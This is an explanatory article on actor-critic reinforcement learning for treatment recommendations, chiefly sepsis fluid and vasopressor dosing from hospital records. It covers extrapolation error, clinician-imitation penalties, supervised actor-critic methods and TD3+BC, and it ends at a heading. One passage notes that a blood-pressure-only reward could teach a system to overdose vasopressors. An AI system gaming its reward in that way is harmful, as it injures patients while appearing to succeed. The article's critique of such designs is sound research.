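# Actor-critic treatment policies shaped by clinicians' actions

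## What is an actor-critic treatment policy, and why tie it to clinicians' actions?

An actor-critic treatment policy is a rule that a computer learns from patient data and that recommends treatments based on a patient's condition. The computer trains two models together. The actor represents the rule and proposes treatments, while the critic estimates how patients will fare in the long run after a given treatment. This method is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from rewards that may arrive much later. Developers of medical systems often also use the treatments clinicians actually gave to shape the policy and keep its recommendations close to accepted practice.

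Much of the research concerns sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids to maintain blood pressure. If fluids alone are not enough, the patient is in septic shock, and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality in septic shock at over 40% and notes that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still in dispute. Large trials have not settled every detail. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) describes a trial with 3,959 patients that tested when to add the drug vasopressin. Some hospitals aimed to add it early, once other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and others waited for 0.4. Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients died under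 the early strategy and 33.0% under the late one.

A doctor adjusts these doses many times over several days, and each adjustment affects the patient's condition at the next one. This makes the problem a natural candidate for reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model treatment as a Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in a state, the clinician takes an action, a reward follows, and the patient moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to a treatment, or to probabilities over treatments.

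The data often come from MIMIC, a series of anonymised databases from one Boston hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, so a policy trained on them starts from that hospital's treatment practices. *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016) covers more than forty thousand critical-care patients from 2001 to 2012. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) cover 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022, and warn that the data reflect the idiosyncrasies of routine practice.

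*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) sets up the sepsis problem on MIMIC-III in a fairly typical way. Each time step has 38 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographics. A chart never captures a patient's whole condition, so a neural network condenses the history so far into a list of numbers, which serves as the state. Each action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible treatments.

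| Level | Fluid in a one-hour step | Fluid in a four-hour step | Highest vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 1 | under 125 mL | under 500 mL | under 0.08 |
| 2 | 125 to 250 mL | 500 to 1,000 mL | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 3 | 250 to 500 mL | 1,000 to 2,000 mL | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 500 mL or more | 2,000 mL or more | 0.45 or more |

The reward is 100 if the patient survives to discharge or to the end of the record, and 0 otherwise. Training uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, which shrinks a reward slightly for each step of delay.

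*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) popularised the four-hour step, and most later sepsis studies kept it. The state has to describe the patient before the treatment decision, but a four-hour summary of vital signs is complete only when the four hours are over. Shengpu Tang and colleagues found that 80% of the sepsis papers they examined paired a treatment with a state measured partly after it, according to Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026). Sun and Tang remove this error by moving the action to the following window, but that can introduce another. If a nurse measures a patient's glucose and changes the insulin dose within the same window, the reading that prompted the change now looks like its result. Frost, Vaidya and Harris found this reversal in more than 70% of such pairs of readings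 and dose changes in MIMIC-IV, in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026).

### What the critic and the actor learn

The critic estimates the Q-value, which is the total future reward expected after giving treatment *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on.

Q(s, a) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With Sun and Tang's reward and no discounting, a Q-value is a survival probability in per cent. They score the clinicians at 94.09 on that scale, and about 94.1% of the patients in their cohort survived.

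Nobody can compute the average directly, so the critic learns from one step at a time. It compares its present estimate with the reward that followed plus its own estimate for the next state, s′, where the policy π would give the treatment π(s′). The gap is the temporal-difference (TD) error, δ:

δ = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a)

The critic then moves its estimate a small fraction α of the way:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

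Suppose the critic scores a dose at 80, there is no immediate reward, and the next state scores 90. The target is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1, the TD error is 9.1, and with α = 0.1 the score rises to 80.91. At the last step there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone. If the critic is a neural network, training adjusts its parameters to make the squared TD error small across all the records, rather than updating a separate entry for each state and treatment.

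The critic guides the actor's updates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) describes a form in which training adjusts the actor to raise the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the recorded states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) describes a variant whose critic scores only states. In this variant, the TD error measures how much better a treatment turned out than the critic predicted, and the actor makes treatments with a positive error more likely. In both forms, the actor learns about outcomes only through the critic, so it inherits the critic's mistakes.

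### Why learning has to be offline

A hospital cannot let a program learn by trying doses on septic patients. Liu and colleagues call such trial and error unethical, and Frost and colleagues argue that it would expose patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial. Developers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of records. Testing is mostly offline too. Of 50 offline studies in healthcare that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three had evaluated their models in a prospective human trial and two in a simulator. The other 45 relied on old records, usually through off-policy evaluation, which estimates from those records how a new policy would have performed.

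The clinician policy, which technical papers call the behaviour policy, is the pattern of treatment in the records. It is unwritten and combines the decisions of many people. A chart shows the dose a patient received but not the doses another doctor might have chosen, so researchers have to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment. Sun and Tang do this by finding the most similar states in the data and counting the treatments clinicians gave in them. Another method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy only to reproduce the recorded actions. It gives a usable estimate of the clinician policy, but without a reward it can't favour the better of two common treatments.

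### How a rare dose comes to look best

In a hypothetical example, 400 patients in a certain state received a moderate vasopressor dose and 280 survived, while two received a high dose and both survived. If the high dose really saves only 55% of such patients, both would still survive about 30% of the time. A critic that fits these records scores the moderate dose at 70 and the high dose at 100, so the actor picks the high dose.

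If the program could treat patients, it would soon correct this mistake. Some patients given the high dose would die, and the first death would produce a TD error of −100. Offline, no new patient receives the high dose, so the score never changes. The error also spreads to earlier treatments. Any treatment that leads to this state now has a target of 0.99 × 100 = 99, although following the policy would earn about 54, so even treatments with plenty of data become overvalued.

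This can happen even if the critic does not overestimate on average, because the actor searches for the highest score. If ten of the 25 treatments were as rare and as poor as the high dose, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of them would show two survivors out of two. Where the records contain no examples, a neural-network critic still returns a score, perhaps by extending a trend from lower doses to doses that no doctor would order.

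Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem extrapolation error, meaning the critic's error on actions that rarely or never appear in the data. They showed it with deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment the data were a million steps from a trained expert. The actor quickly drifted to actions unlike the expert's, the critic's values diverged, and the program failed to learn. In another, two programs learned from identical data, and the one that was not collecting the data did much worse in every trial. The size of the effect in robots may not carry over to patients, but the mechanism requires only a fixed dataset and an actor that maximises the critic's estimated values. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* applies the same algorithm to sepsis.

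The main technical reason for tying a policy to clinicians' actions is that the critic can be given some trust within the support of the data, meaning the combinations of state and treatment that occur often enough to learn from, and clinicians' choices determine which combinations those are. The medical reason is that a policy can earn a high reward while harming patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out that a reward based only on blood pressure could teach a system to overdose vasopressors, causing long-term harm that the reward doesn't measure. A policy that has to stay near real prescriptions is less able to increase its reward in such harmful ways. Gottesman and colleagues expect learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

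### Two meanings of "safe"

A recommendation may be safe in the sense that it is close to accepted practice or that it is unlikely to harm the patient. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports these as separate categories, clinician agreement and safety. The two often coincide, since clinicians avoid most of the obviously dangerous doses, but a recommendation can meet one standard without meeting the other.

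In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) compared a model trained to reproduce clinicians' doses with an actor-critic policy that was also trained to maximize a reward. The imitation model matched the clinicians' doses far more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742. They then changed only lactate, a blood marker of worsening shock, raising it in the test records. The actor-critic policy increased treatment by about 10%, in line with guidelines, while the imitation model cut it by about 15% at moderate to high lactate. Ren and Liao attribute the cut to dying patients in the data whose doctors had moved to comfort care and withdrawn the drugs. Giving a sicker patient less support is hard to defend, although the test measured conformity with guidelines, not deaths.

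A policy can also depart from a hospital's usual practice without being clearly worse. A policy that added vasopressin at 0.1 would count as a departure in a hospital that waits for 0.4, but the trial of those two thresholds found similar mortality.

Accepted practice is itself an imprecise target, because it often includes several doses of unequal merit. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave written cases to 228 critical-care physicians in the United States. Without computer advice, the physicians chose on average 7.7 different treatments per case out of 14 to 16 options, and a panel of sepsis experts had rated only 47.1% of their choices optimal. The cases were deliberately hard, so routine care is probably more uniform.

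### Where a clinician's action can enter

One place is the actor's training objective. A clinician term penalises the distance between the actor's proposal and the recorded dose *a*, so that training minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) + β × (π(s) − a)²

Ren and Liao's actor-critic policy uses a version of this with β = 2.5, extra weight on steps where clinicians gave a drug, and a further term for predicting the patient's next state. At β = 0 the actor follows the critic alone; as β grows, training approaches behaviour cloning. Supervised actor-critic systems, whose actor also learns from an expert's actions, belong to the same family. The result depends on the weight; in the invented case above, the actor would choose the moderate dose only if the penalty on the high dose exceeded 30 points. If the high dose really were 30 points better, the same penalty would block a real improvement.

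Clinicians' actions can also shape the critic. Ren and Liao add a penalty that lowers the critic's scores for treatments in general relative to its scores for the recorded ones. Sun and Tang instead leave a next treatment out of the critic's target if its estimated probability under the clinician policy is below a threshold. A 1% threshold would exclude the high dose, which 2 of 402 patients received.

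Finally, a clinician can determine the action carried out, whatever the policy proposed. This happens in decision support, where the system only advises, but not in autonomous treatment, where the system delivers the dose itself, as an "artificial pancreas" does with insulin. Sepsis systems are almost always meant as decision support, though the distinction is not always clear. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, for example, calls the AI Clinician's dosing suggestions "semi-autonomous".

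Sivaraman and colleagues measured how much the clinician's presence matters, using a system that ranks treatments by predicted mortality and has no actor or critic. Always following its single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice in 31.8% of the decisions. Physicians who saw the recommendation and decided for themselves chose optimally in 56.3%, often by changing a weak recommendation to a neighbouring dose, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over physicians without advice. The physicians also did not reliably reject poor recommendations. They chose the system's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the recommendation's influence was not detectably weaker when the plan was poor.

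## How can an expert's actions and a critic train the same policy?

Engineers first combined an expert with a critic in robotics, where the expert could correct the machine while it moved. Rosenstein and Barto (2002) gave the method its general form in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*. They trace the idea to two independent projects, one by Clouse and Utgoff (1992) and the other by Benbrahim and Franklin (1997), who taught a robot to walk in *Biped Dynamic Walking Using Reinforcement Learning*.

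### Guardians for a walking robot

The robot had two legs with six motorised joints. It pushed a wheeled cart, which kept it from falling sideways but not forwards or backwards. A central controller set the joint positions from the timing and length of the step, with no information about whether the robot was leaning. Benbrahim and Franklin added "guardians", each of which monitored one constraint. The guardians for posture and body height could change the joint commands, while those for foot clearance and energy use only evaluated the result.

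The posture guardian acted only when the body leaned more than 9 degrees from vertical. The robot then carried out the average of the central controller's command and the guardian's. The central controller learned from these corrected movements as well as from the grades, so the guardians both protected the robot and helped train the controller. The posture guardian intervened almost 100% of the time early in learning and about 15% of the time later. Benbrahim and Franklin did not expect that figure to reach zero, because the central controller couldn't sense the body's lean and so couldn't correct it.

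The guardians did not prevent every fall. After training in simulation, the real robot walked for less than three seconds on average. It then needed about three hours of walking practice, with an extra guardian for large leans. Falls and restarts took about three more hours.

### One number for control and learning

Rosenstein and Barto call the expert the supervisor. It can be a person or a simple controller that does the job safely but not very well. A component called the gain scheduler blends the supervisor's action with the actor's, and the machine carries out the blend:

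a = k(aA + aE) + (1 − k)aS

aA is the actor's action, aS is the supervisor's, and aE is a small random variation that lets the actor try new actions. The gain k measures the actor's autonomy, from 0, where the supervisor has full control, to 1, where the actor does. The gain can differ from state to state. An actor could lower k when it needs help, a supervisor could lower it after losing confidence in the actor, or a human operator could switch control between the two.

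The same number determines what the actor learns from. After each step, its parameters w change as follows:

w ← w + α[kδaE + (1 − k)(aS − aA)]∇wπA(s)

The last factor, ∇wπA(s), measures how the actor's output responds to each parameter, so it converts a desired change in the action into a change in the parameters. The step size α keeps each change small. In the first term in the bracket, δ is the TD error of a critic that scores only states. The actor moves towards the random variation it has just tried when δ is positive, and away from it when δ is negative. The second term uses the supervisory error, aS − aA, which always points from the actor's action towards the expert's.

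Suppose the actor proposes a dose of 0.50 units and the expert would give 0.30. Exploration adds 0.10, and the TD error is +0.5.

| | k = 0.8 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose carried out | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Critic's pull, kδaE | +0.04 | +0.025 |
| Expert's pull, (1 − k)(aS − aA) | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.075 |

At k = 0.8, the expert's and the critic's pulls cancel, and the actor keeps proposing 0.50. At k = 0.5, the expert's pull is stronger, and if the actor stores one dose for each state and α is 0.1, its next proposal is 0.4925.

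The balance also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplied all rewards by 100, the TD error would be +50 and the critic's pull at k = 0.5 would be +2.5, which would far outweigh the expert's −0.10. Rosenstein and Barto note that in practice the TD error may need its own scaling factor. So k alone doesn't determine how much the expert influences learning.

### Should the critic be able to overrule the expert's correction?

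In the two earlier designs the TD error multiplied the expert's correction as well. In Rosenstein and Barto's notation, the older rule is roughly this:

w ← w + αδ[kaE + (1 − k)(aS − aA)]∇wπA(s)

The bracket now equals the difference between the action the machine carried out and the one the actor proposed. The rule therefore moves the actor towards the action carried out if the result was better than the critic predicted, and away from it otherwise. This works if the critic is right.

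The critic is usually wrong early in training, when the expert's guidance is most useful to the actor. In the example at k = 0.5, the expert's pull was −0.10. If an untrained critic produces a TD error of −0.5, the older rule turns that pull into +0.05, and the actor moves away from the expert's dose. If the TD error is near zero, the pull almost vanishes, even though the actor may still be far from the expert. Under the newer rule, the pull stays at −0.10 in both cases.

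Rosenstein and Barto accept that the older rule may suit a designer who trusts the critic more than the supervisor. The supervisor then mainly suggests actions to try. Their own rule has the opposite weakness, which later hospital systems inherited: it copies an expert's mistake no matter how badly the mistake turns out.

### Steering a ship with a mediocre supervisor

Rosenstein and Barto tested the method on a simulated ship that had to reach a goal as quickly as possible through a current. The supervisor always steered straight for the goal. It got there, but the current slowed it down and the trip took 1,111 seconds. The fastest possible route takes 536.6 seconds.

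The gain started at 0 everywhere and rose in each part of the water as the ship passed through it more often. It slowly fell again in places the ship seldom visited, which returned control to the supervisor. With this arrangement, the ship reached the goal on the first trial, which Rosenstein and Barto call virtually impossible for reinforcement learning alone. Over ten runs, the travel time dropped quickly in the first 100 trials and then approached the optimum more slowly.

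They compared this with two-phase training, in which the actor and critic learned under full supervision for 1,000 trials and then by reinforcement learning alone. The two-phase ship collected less reward over the whole experiment. It appeared to do much better once the second phase began, but it had gained nothing during the first 1,000 trials. That lost reward doesn't matter for a system that learns from old records, because it treats no patients while it learns to copy clinicians' actions. The second phase is riskier offline, though, because once the actor stops learning from the expert, nothing in its training keeps it near treatments the critic has data on.

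The ship example also shows why the supervisor's influence should eventually end. As long as k is below 1, the straight-line supervisor keeps steering the actor off the faster route, and the critic has to correct for this at every step. Rosenstein and Barto list this among the unsolved difficulties, noting that input from the supervisor can quickly undo what reinforcement learning has achieved.

Blending can also make performance worse at first. Rosenstein and Barto repeated the exercise in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller* (2004) with a real seven-jointed arm that had to reach a target with little effort. After 120 trials, the arm used about 20% less effort than under the supervisor alone, although the movement took slightly longer (4.34 seconds against 4.16). But during the first 10 to 20 trials, it did worse than the supervisor. The untrained actor commanded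 a speed of zero, so averaging its commands with the supervisor's made the arm move slowly while it strained against gravity. Rosenstein and Barto also describe letting the supervisor override the actor completely where safety matters most.

### From robots to prescriptions

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2018) applied the combination to hospital records. Wang, He and colleagues present joint training on both signals as their main novelty, although Rosenstein and Barto's actor had already learned from both at once. The larger change was that their system, SRL-RNN, learned from a fixed set of records and had no supervisor to consult.

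SRL-RNN recommends a set of drugs for each day of a hospital stay. It chooses from 1,000 individual drugs or, in a coarser version, 180 drug categories. The actor outputs a probability for each drug. The reward is +15 if the patient survives, −15 if the patient dies, and 0 on all earlier days.

The first part of the actor's objective is the usual one, the critic's average score for the actor's own prescriptions:

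J_RL = the average of Q(s, π(s))

The second part is the clinician term. Let a be 1 if the doctor prescribed a certain drug and 0 if not, and let p be the actor's probability for that drug. The disagreement between them is the cross-entropy, averaged over drugs and records:

J_SL = the average of −[a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)]

If the doctor gave the drug and the actor's probability was 0.9, the disagreement is about 0.11. If the actor's probability was 0.1, it is about 2.3. Confident departures from the doctor's choice therefore cost far more than hesitant ones. Training then maximises a weighted combination of the two parts:

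J = (1 − ε)J_RL − εJ_SL

At ε = 1 only behaviour cloning remains, and the best p for a drug is the proportion of doctors who prescribed it in that state. For lower values of ε, dividing J by 1 − ε doesn't move its maximum and gives the clinician term a weight of ε/(1 − ε), which has the same role as β in the penalty introduced earlier. An ε of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1, and an ε of 0.6 to a β of 1.5.

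A simplified case with a single drug shows the effect of the weight ε. Suppose the critic's score rises by 2 points as p goes from 0 to 1, and no doctor in the records gave the drug to patients in this state. The maximum of J is then at p = 0.875 if ε is 0.2, and at p = 0.5 if ε is 0.5. The actor drops the drug altogether only when ε reaches two-thirds. If half the doctors had prescribed the drug, the actor would settle at about p = 0.81 with ε at 0.5. The clinician term penalizes a treatment that no doctor gave but doesn't forbid it, and a high enough score from the critic can outweigh the penalty.

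The clinician term also does not depend on the patient's outcome, which affects training only through the critic. Under this term, a prescription that preceded a death influences the actor as strongly as one that preceded a recovery.

### The critic and the patient's history

The critic in SRL-RNN learns from the usual TD error, which is the difference between the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) and the critic's score for the drugs that the doctor prescribed. Here π(s′) is the set of drugs that the actor would recommend the next day. Wang and colleagues compute the target with slowly updated copies of both networks, so that it changes only gradually as the critic learns.

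The critic's training includes no clinician term. With 1,000 drugs that a doctor may or may not give, the records contain only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000 possible prescriptions, so extrapolation error can still enter through the next day's value. The clinician term reduces this risk only indirectly, by making the actor less likely to propose the prescriptions on which the critic is least reliable.

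Like the sepsis model of Sun and Tang, SRL-RNN condenses the patient's history into the state. It uses a long short-term memory network, a recurrent neural network that carries a summary forward from one day to the next. A heart rate of 110 can then count differently in a patient who was at 140 yesterday and in one who was at 80. This summary replaces s in all the formulas above. Making recommendations requires only this network and the actor, because the critic is used only during training.

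*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) still uses this combination. It trains an actor on a critic's value and a distance penalty, with a recurrent summary of the patient's history. The critic's scores are divided by their average size before the two terms are weighted. Without such a step, the balance set by a given ε depends on the scale of the rewards. If Wang and colleagues had used rewards of +150 and −150, they would have needed an ε of about 0.91 to keep the balance they had at ε = 0.5.

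### What Wang and colleagues found

SRL-RNN was trained and tested on 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, with a tenth of them held back for the final test. Its agreement with doctors was measured by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of drugs on both the doctor's and the model's lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

Wang and colleagues describe a patient who arrived after a road accident with a brain haemorrhage and other injuries. On the first day the doctor prescribed six drugs and SRL-RNN recommended seven. Four were on both lists and nine on at least one, so the Jaccard coefficient was 4/9, or 0.44. SRL-RNN left out mannitol, which doctors use to reduce swelling in the brain, and vitamin K, which helps blood to clot. It added morphine, fentanyl and acetaminophen. Wang and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that severe trauma calls for full sedation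 early on, though acetaminophen is an ordinary painkiller. The Jaccard coefficient doesn't show whether the difference was justified, because it counts every drug equally, so leaving out mannitol lowers the score no more than leaving out a stomach tablet.

For the 180 drug categories, they report these results:

| Model | Agreement with doctors (Jaccard) | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| SRL-RNN | 0.563 | 0.153 |
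| Earlier supervised actor-critic, adapted to deep networks | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| Recurrent network trained only on doctors' prescriptions | 0.512 | 0.217 |
| Q-learning with doctors' prescriptions added | 0.206 | 0.198 |
| Q-learning alone | 0.109 | 0.203 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced prescriptions that overlapped little with the doctors'. Adding the doctors' prescriptions to the same Q-learning method nearly doubled agreement, to 0.206, but the three models at the top of the table all exceeded 0.5.

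It is less obvious why SRL-RNN agreed with doctors more closely than a network trained only to imitate them. The two models also differ in design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of adding a critic. Wang and colleagues varied ε within SRL-RNN and got the best results for agreement and estimated mortality at weights of 0.5 and 0.6. These results are better evidence that the two signals helped each other, but they don't explain why a larger share of imitation should make a model worse at imitating. Perhaps the reward made it less likely to memorise quirks of the training records.

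The estimated mortality figures are weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues derived them from learned Q-values and the deaths of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. The paper's best-known claim is a reduction in estimated mortality of up to 4.4%. This matches the 4.4-percentage-point gap between two models that chose individual drugs, Q-learning with doctors' prescriptions (0.201) and SRL-RNN (0.157). The comparison does not include the doctors themselves, so the figure does not mean that SRL-RNN would have saved 4.4% more patients than they did.

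### Ventilators and sedation

Two years later Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used the same weighted objective for patients on mechanical ventilators. Every ten minutes their system chose whether to keep the patient on the ventilator and which of four dose levels of the sedative propofol to give. They compared it with an actor-critic method without the clinician term.

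The data and the reward came from *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019). That study started with 8,860 admissions and excluded those with less than 24 hours of ventilation, as well as patients who were not successfully discharged. Romero-Hernández and Camara report that 707 cases remained. The reward favoured stable vital signs and successful removal of the breathing tube. It penalised removing the tube when oxygen readings were unsuitable, and reinserting it. Because the data excluded patients who died, neither the actor nor the critic could learn which decisions tended to precede a death.

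| | With clinician term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on ventilation | 99.55% | 99.48% |
| Training episodes to reach 99% agreement on ventilation | 20 | 60 |
| Agreement on sedative level | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Mean squared error of sedative dose | 2.49 | 3.10 |

The clearest benefit was speed, since the supervised version reached 99% agreement in a third of the training. Its final advantage on ventilation was 0.07 percentage points, or seven decisions in ten thousand.

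Both ventilation figures are less impressive than they look. Doctors do not reconsider the ventilator every ten minutes, and the system's input included whether the patient was currently on it. A hypothetical 48-hour stay has 288 decisions. If the doctors removed the tube once, a rule that never changed anything would agree with them on 287 of the 288, or 99.65%, but would miss the removal, the only decision that mattered. An overall agreement rate can't show whether a policy gets the timing of that decision right.

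Sedation was a harder test. The two versions matched the clinicians' dose level equally often, but the supervised version missed by less, as measured by squared error. Even this result needs some caution, because the plain version's overall agreement of 41.5% is slightly higher than its agreement in any of the patient groups that Yu and colleagues report separately (34% to 41%).

They conclude that staying closer to the clinicians' strategy "improves the therapeutic effect", but their experiments did not test this. They did not measure patient outcomes or count hazardous recommendations, such as taking a patient off the ventilator too early. Frost and colleagues list this study and the one by Wang and colleagues among those that relied only on retrospective evaluation. Both studies are part of the method's history, but neither provides grounds for using its policy on patients.

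### What the expert no longer does

In Rosenstein and Barto's design, the gain k sets both how much of the expert's action the machine carries out and how strongly that action trains the actor. The clinical versions kept only the second role. Their weight ε is part of the training objective and is not applied to individual recommendations after training.

The difference matters most when the actor makes a large mistake. Suppose that in an unfamiliar state the actor proposes a dose of 2.0 where the expert would give 0.30. With k at 0.1 and no exploration, Rosenstein and Barto's blend is 0.47, so the robot's action is close to the expert's, and the actor is corrected immediately. A policy trained with Wang and colleagues' method recommends the full 2.0, however large ε was during training. A doctor may refuse the recommendation, but that safeguard is outside the algorithm and depends on the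 doctor noticing the mistake.

An expert available only through records also can't respond to new situations. A live supervisor can act in whatever state the machine reaches, including states that only the actor's mistakes would lead to, but records contain clinicians' actions only for the states their patients reached. If a learned policy led a patient into an unusual state, there might be no recorded decision from a similar state for the actor to have learned from.

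SRL-RNN also lacks the ship experiment's adjustable gain, k, which rose where the actor had experience and fell back where it did not. SRL-RNN applies one constant to every patient, so a common condition with thousands of examples gets the same weight as a rare one with a handful. The constant also does not shrink during training. Offline, this is partly a protection, because the critic can no longer check a discovery by exploring, as the ship's critic could.

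A second experiment by Rosenstein and Barto is closer to bedside advice. A person used a computer mouse to guide a simulated robot arm that had to put a peg into one of several slots. After five to ten trials the actor could propose sensible movements, but it had no information about which slot the person wanted. In one trial it headed for the wrong slot, the person briefly corrected it, and it finished the job. Rosenstein and Barto considered full autonomy undesirable for this task. Clinicians often have similar information that isn't in the chart, such as a patient's wishes. A clinician term can teach an actor what doctors usually did, but it can't supply what one doctor knows about a particular patient.

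Some later designs use an estimate of the clinician policy when choosing each action. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2024), a "supervisor network" learns to mimic physicians, and the policy may choose only among actions that this network rates as likely. The supervisor network is trained on old records, so it can rule out an unusual dose but can't respond to anything missing from those records.

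*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a system that keeps the clinicians' influence separate from the critic's. A language model is trained on clinicians' recorded actions, without a reward, to propose treatments, and a critic then selects one of them. The critic's errors can lead to a poor selection, but they can't change what the language model learns to propose.

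## How do newer methods limit how far the actor may depart from practice?

Since 2019, researchers have developed limits aimed directly at extrapolation error, mostly on simulated robots and video games, and medical studies have adopted them. A distance penalty lets the actor propose any treatment but worsens its training score the further it moves from the recorded one. A support constraint rules out treatments that the records contain too rarely and lets the critic choose freely among the rest. (Conservative Q-learning works on the critic instead, by lowering its scores for treatments outside the records.)

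### A penalty on distance

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would make an existing algorithm work offline. They started from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that trains two critics and learns from the lower of their scores, and added a behaviour-cloning term for the actor. In the resulting method, TD3+BC, the actor minimises

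−λQ(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

This is the clinician term from earlier with the weight moved to the critic's side. λ corresponds to 1/β, so a larger λ means a weaker limit. Fujimoto and Gu calculate it from the data:

λ = α / (the average size of Q(s, a) over the records)

"A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning", which introduced TD3+BC, sets α, the weight on estimated value relative to imitation of the recorded actions, to 2.5. It divides this weight by the average size of the value estimates, so that the balance between value and imitation does not depend on the size of the rewards. The sedation study by Romero-Hernández and Camara uses the same method.

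A small calculation shows how strong the limit is. Suppose that near the clinician's dose the critic's score rises by g points for each extra unit of the drug. Each added unit then earns the actor λg, while the penalty grows at twice the distance already moved. The two balance at

π(s) − a = λg / 2

If the average Q-value is 12.5, λ is 0.2. A slope of 1 point per unit then moves the actor 0.1 units from the clinician's dose. If the critic has extrapolated badly and the slope is 20, the actor moves 2 units. The formula sets no maximum, so a slope of 200 would move it 20 units unless the developer had capped the dose separately. Rescaling doesn't prevent this, because a steep slope in one unusual state barely changes the average over all records. The penalty therefore restrains the actor least where the critic's scores change most steeply with dose, and that steepness may be an extrapolation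 error.

On 15 datasets from simulated walking robots, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while the two leading alternatives each took more than two hours. Fujimoto and Gu also found that, with every offline method they examined, including their own, a trained policy could have a reasonable average score and still do very badly in some of its ten test episodes. Its performance also depended on exactly when training stopped. They say these problems call into question the use of such methods where safety is critical. An average over many patients could similarly hide very bad results for some of them.

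### When clinicians disagree

The penalty compares the actor's dose with one recorded dose at a time, but a TD3+BC actor must give the same dose to all patients in the same state, even if half of the clinicians gave 0 units and the other half gave 10.

| Actor's dose | Squared distance from 0 | Squared distance from 10 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
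| 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The lowest penalty is at 5, a dose nobody gave. With a constant slope g, the actor settles λg/2 from the clinicians' average dose, whether all of them gave that dose or none did. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) illustrates the same effect in pure imitation, where a model trained on squared error takes the middle action between two groups of demonstrations. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "detrimental action-averaging" and links it to policies with a single peak, including those of TD3+BC.

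A middle dose of 5 units may be adequate if the doses of 0 and 10 units reflect the habits of two hospitals. But if clinicians gave 10 units to patients they were trying to save and 0 to patients in comfort care, 5 suits neither group. In both cases the records contain no outcomes for 5 units, so the term meant to keep the actor near the data has moved it away from them.

A critic that rightly prefers 10 may not be able to correct this. With λ at 0.2, 10 becomes the better choice only if the critic scores it more than 125 points above 5, which is impossible if scores run from 0 to 100. If the designer rescaled the doses to run from −1 to 1, the margin would only need to be 5 points. The units of the dose therefore affect the limit too, and dividing by the average Q-value doesn't correct for them.

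Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022), in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested TD3+BC and a diffusion model on 10,000 invented actions in four tight clusters, near the top, bottom, left and right of a square. Each cluster had a different average reward. TD3+BC failed to settle on the best cluster because its imitation term pulled it towards the empty space between the clusters. The diffusion model, which produces an action by removing random noise in steps, reproduced all four clusters and found the best one when guided by a critic.

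Choosing among separate dose levels also avoids the problem. A policy with a separate probability for each level can give half its probability to 0, half to 10 and none to 5. However, its dose recommendations are less precise.

### A penalty against under-dosing in sepsis

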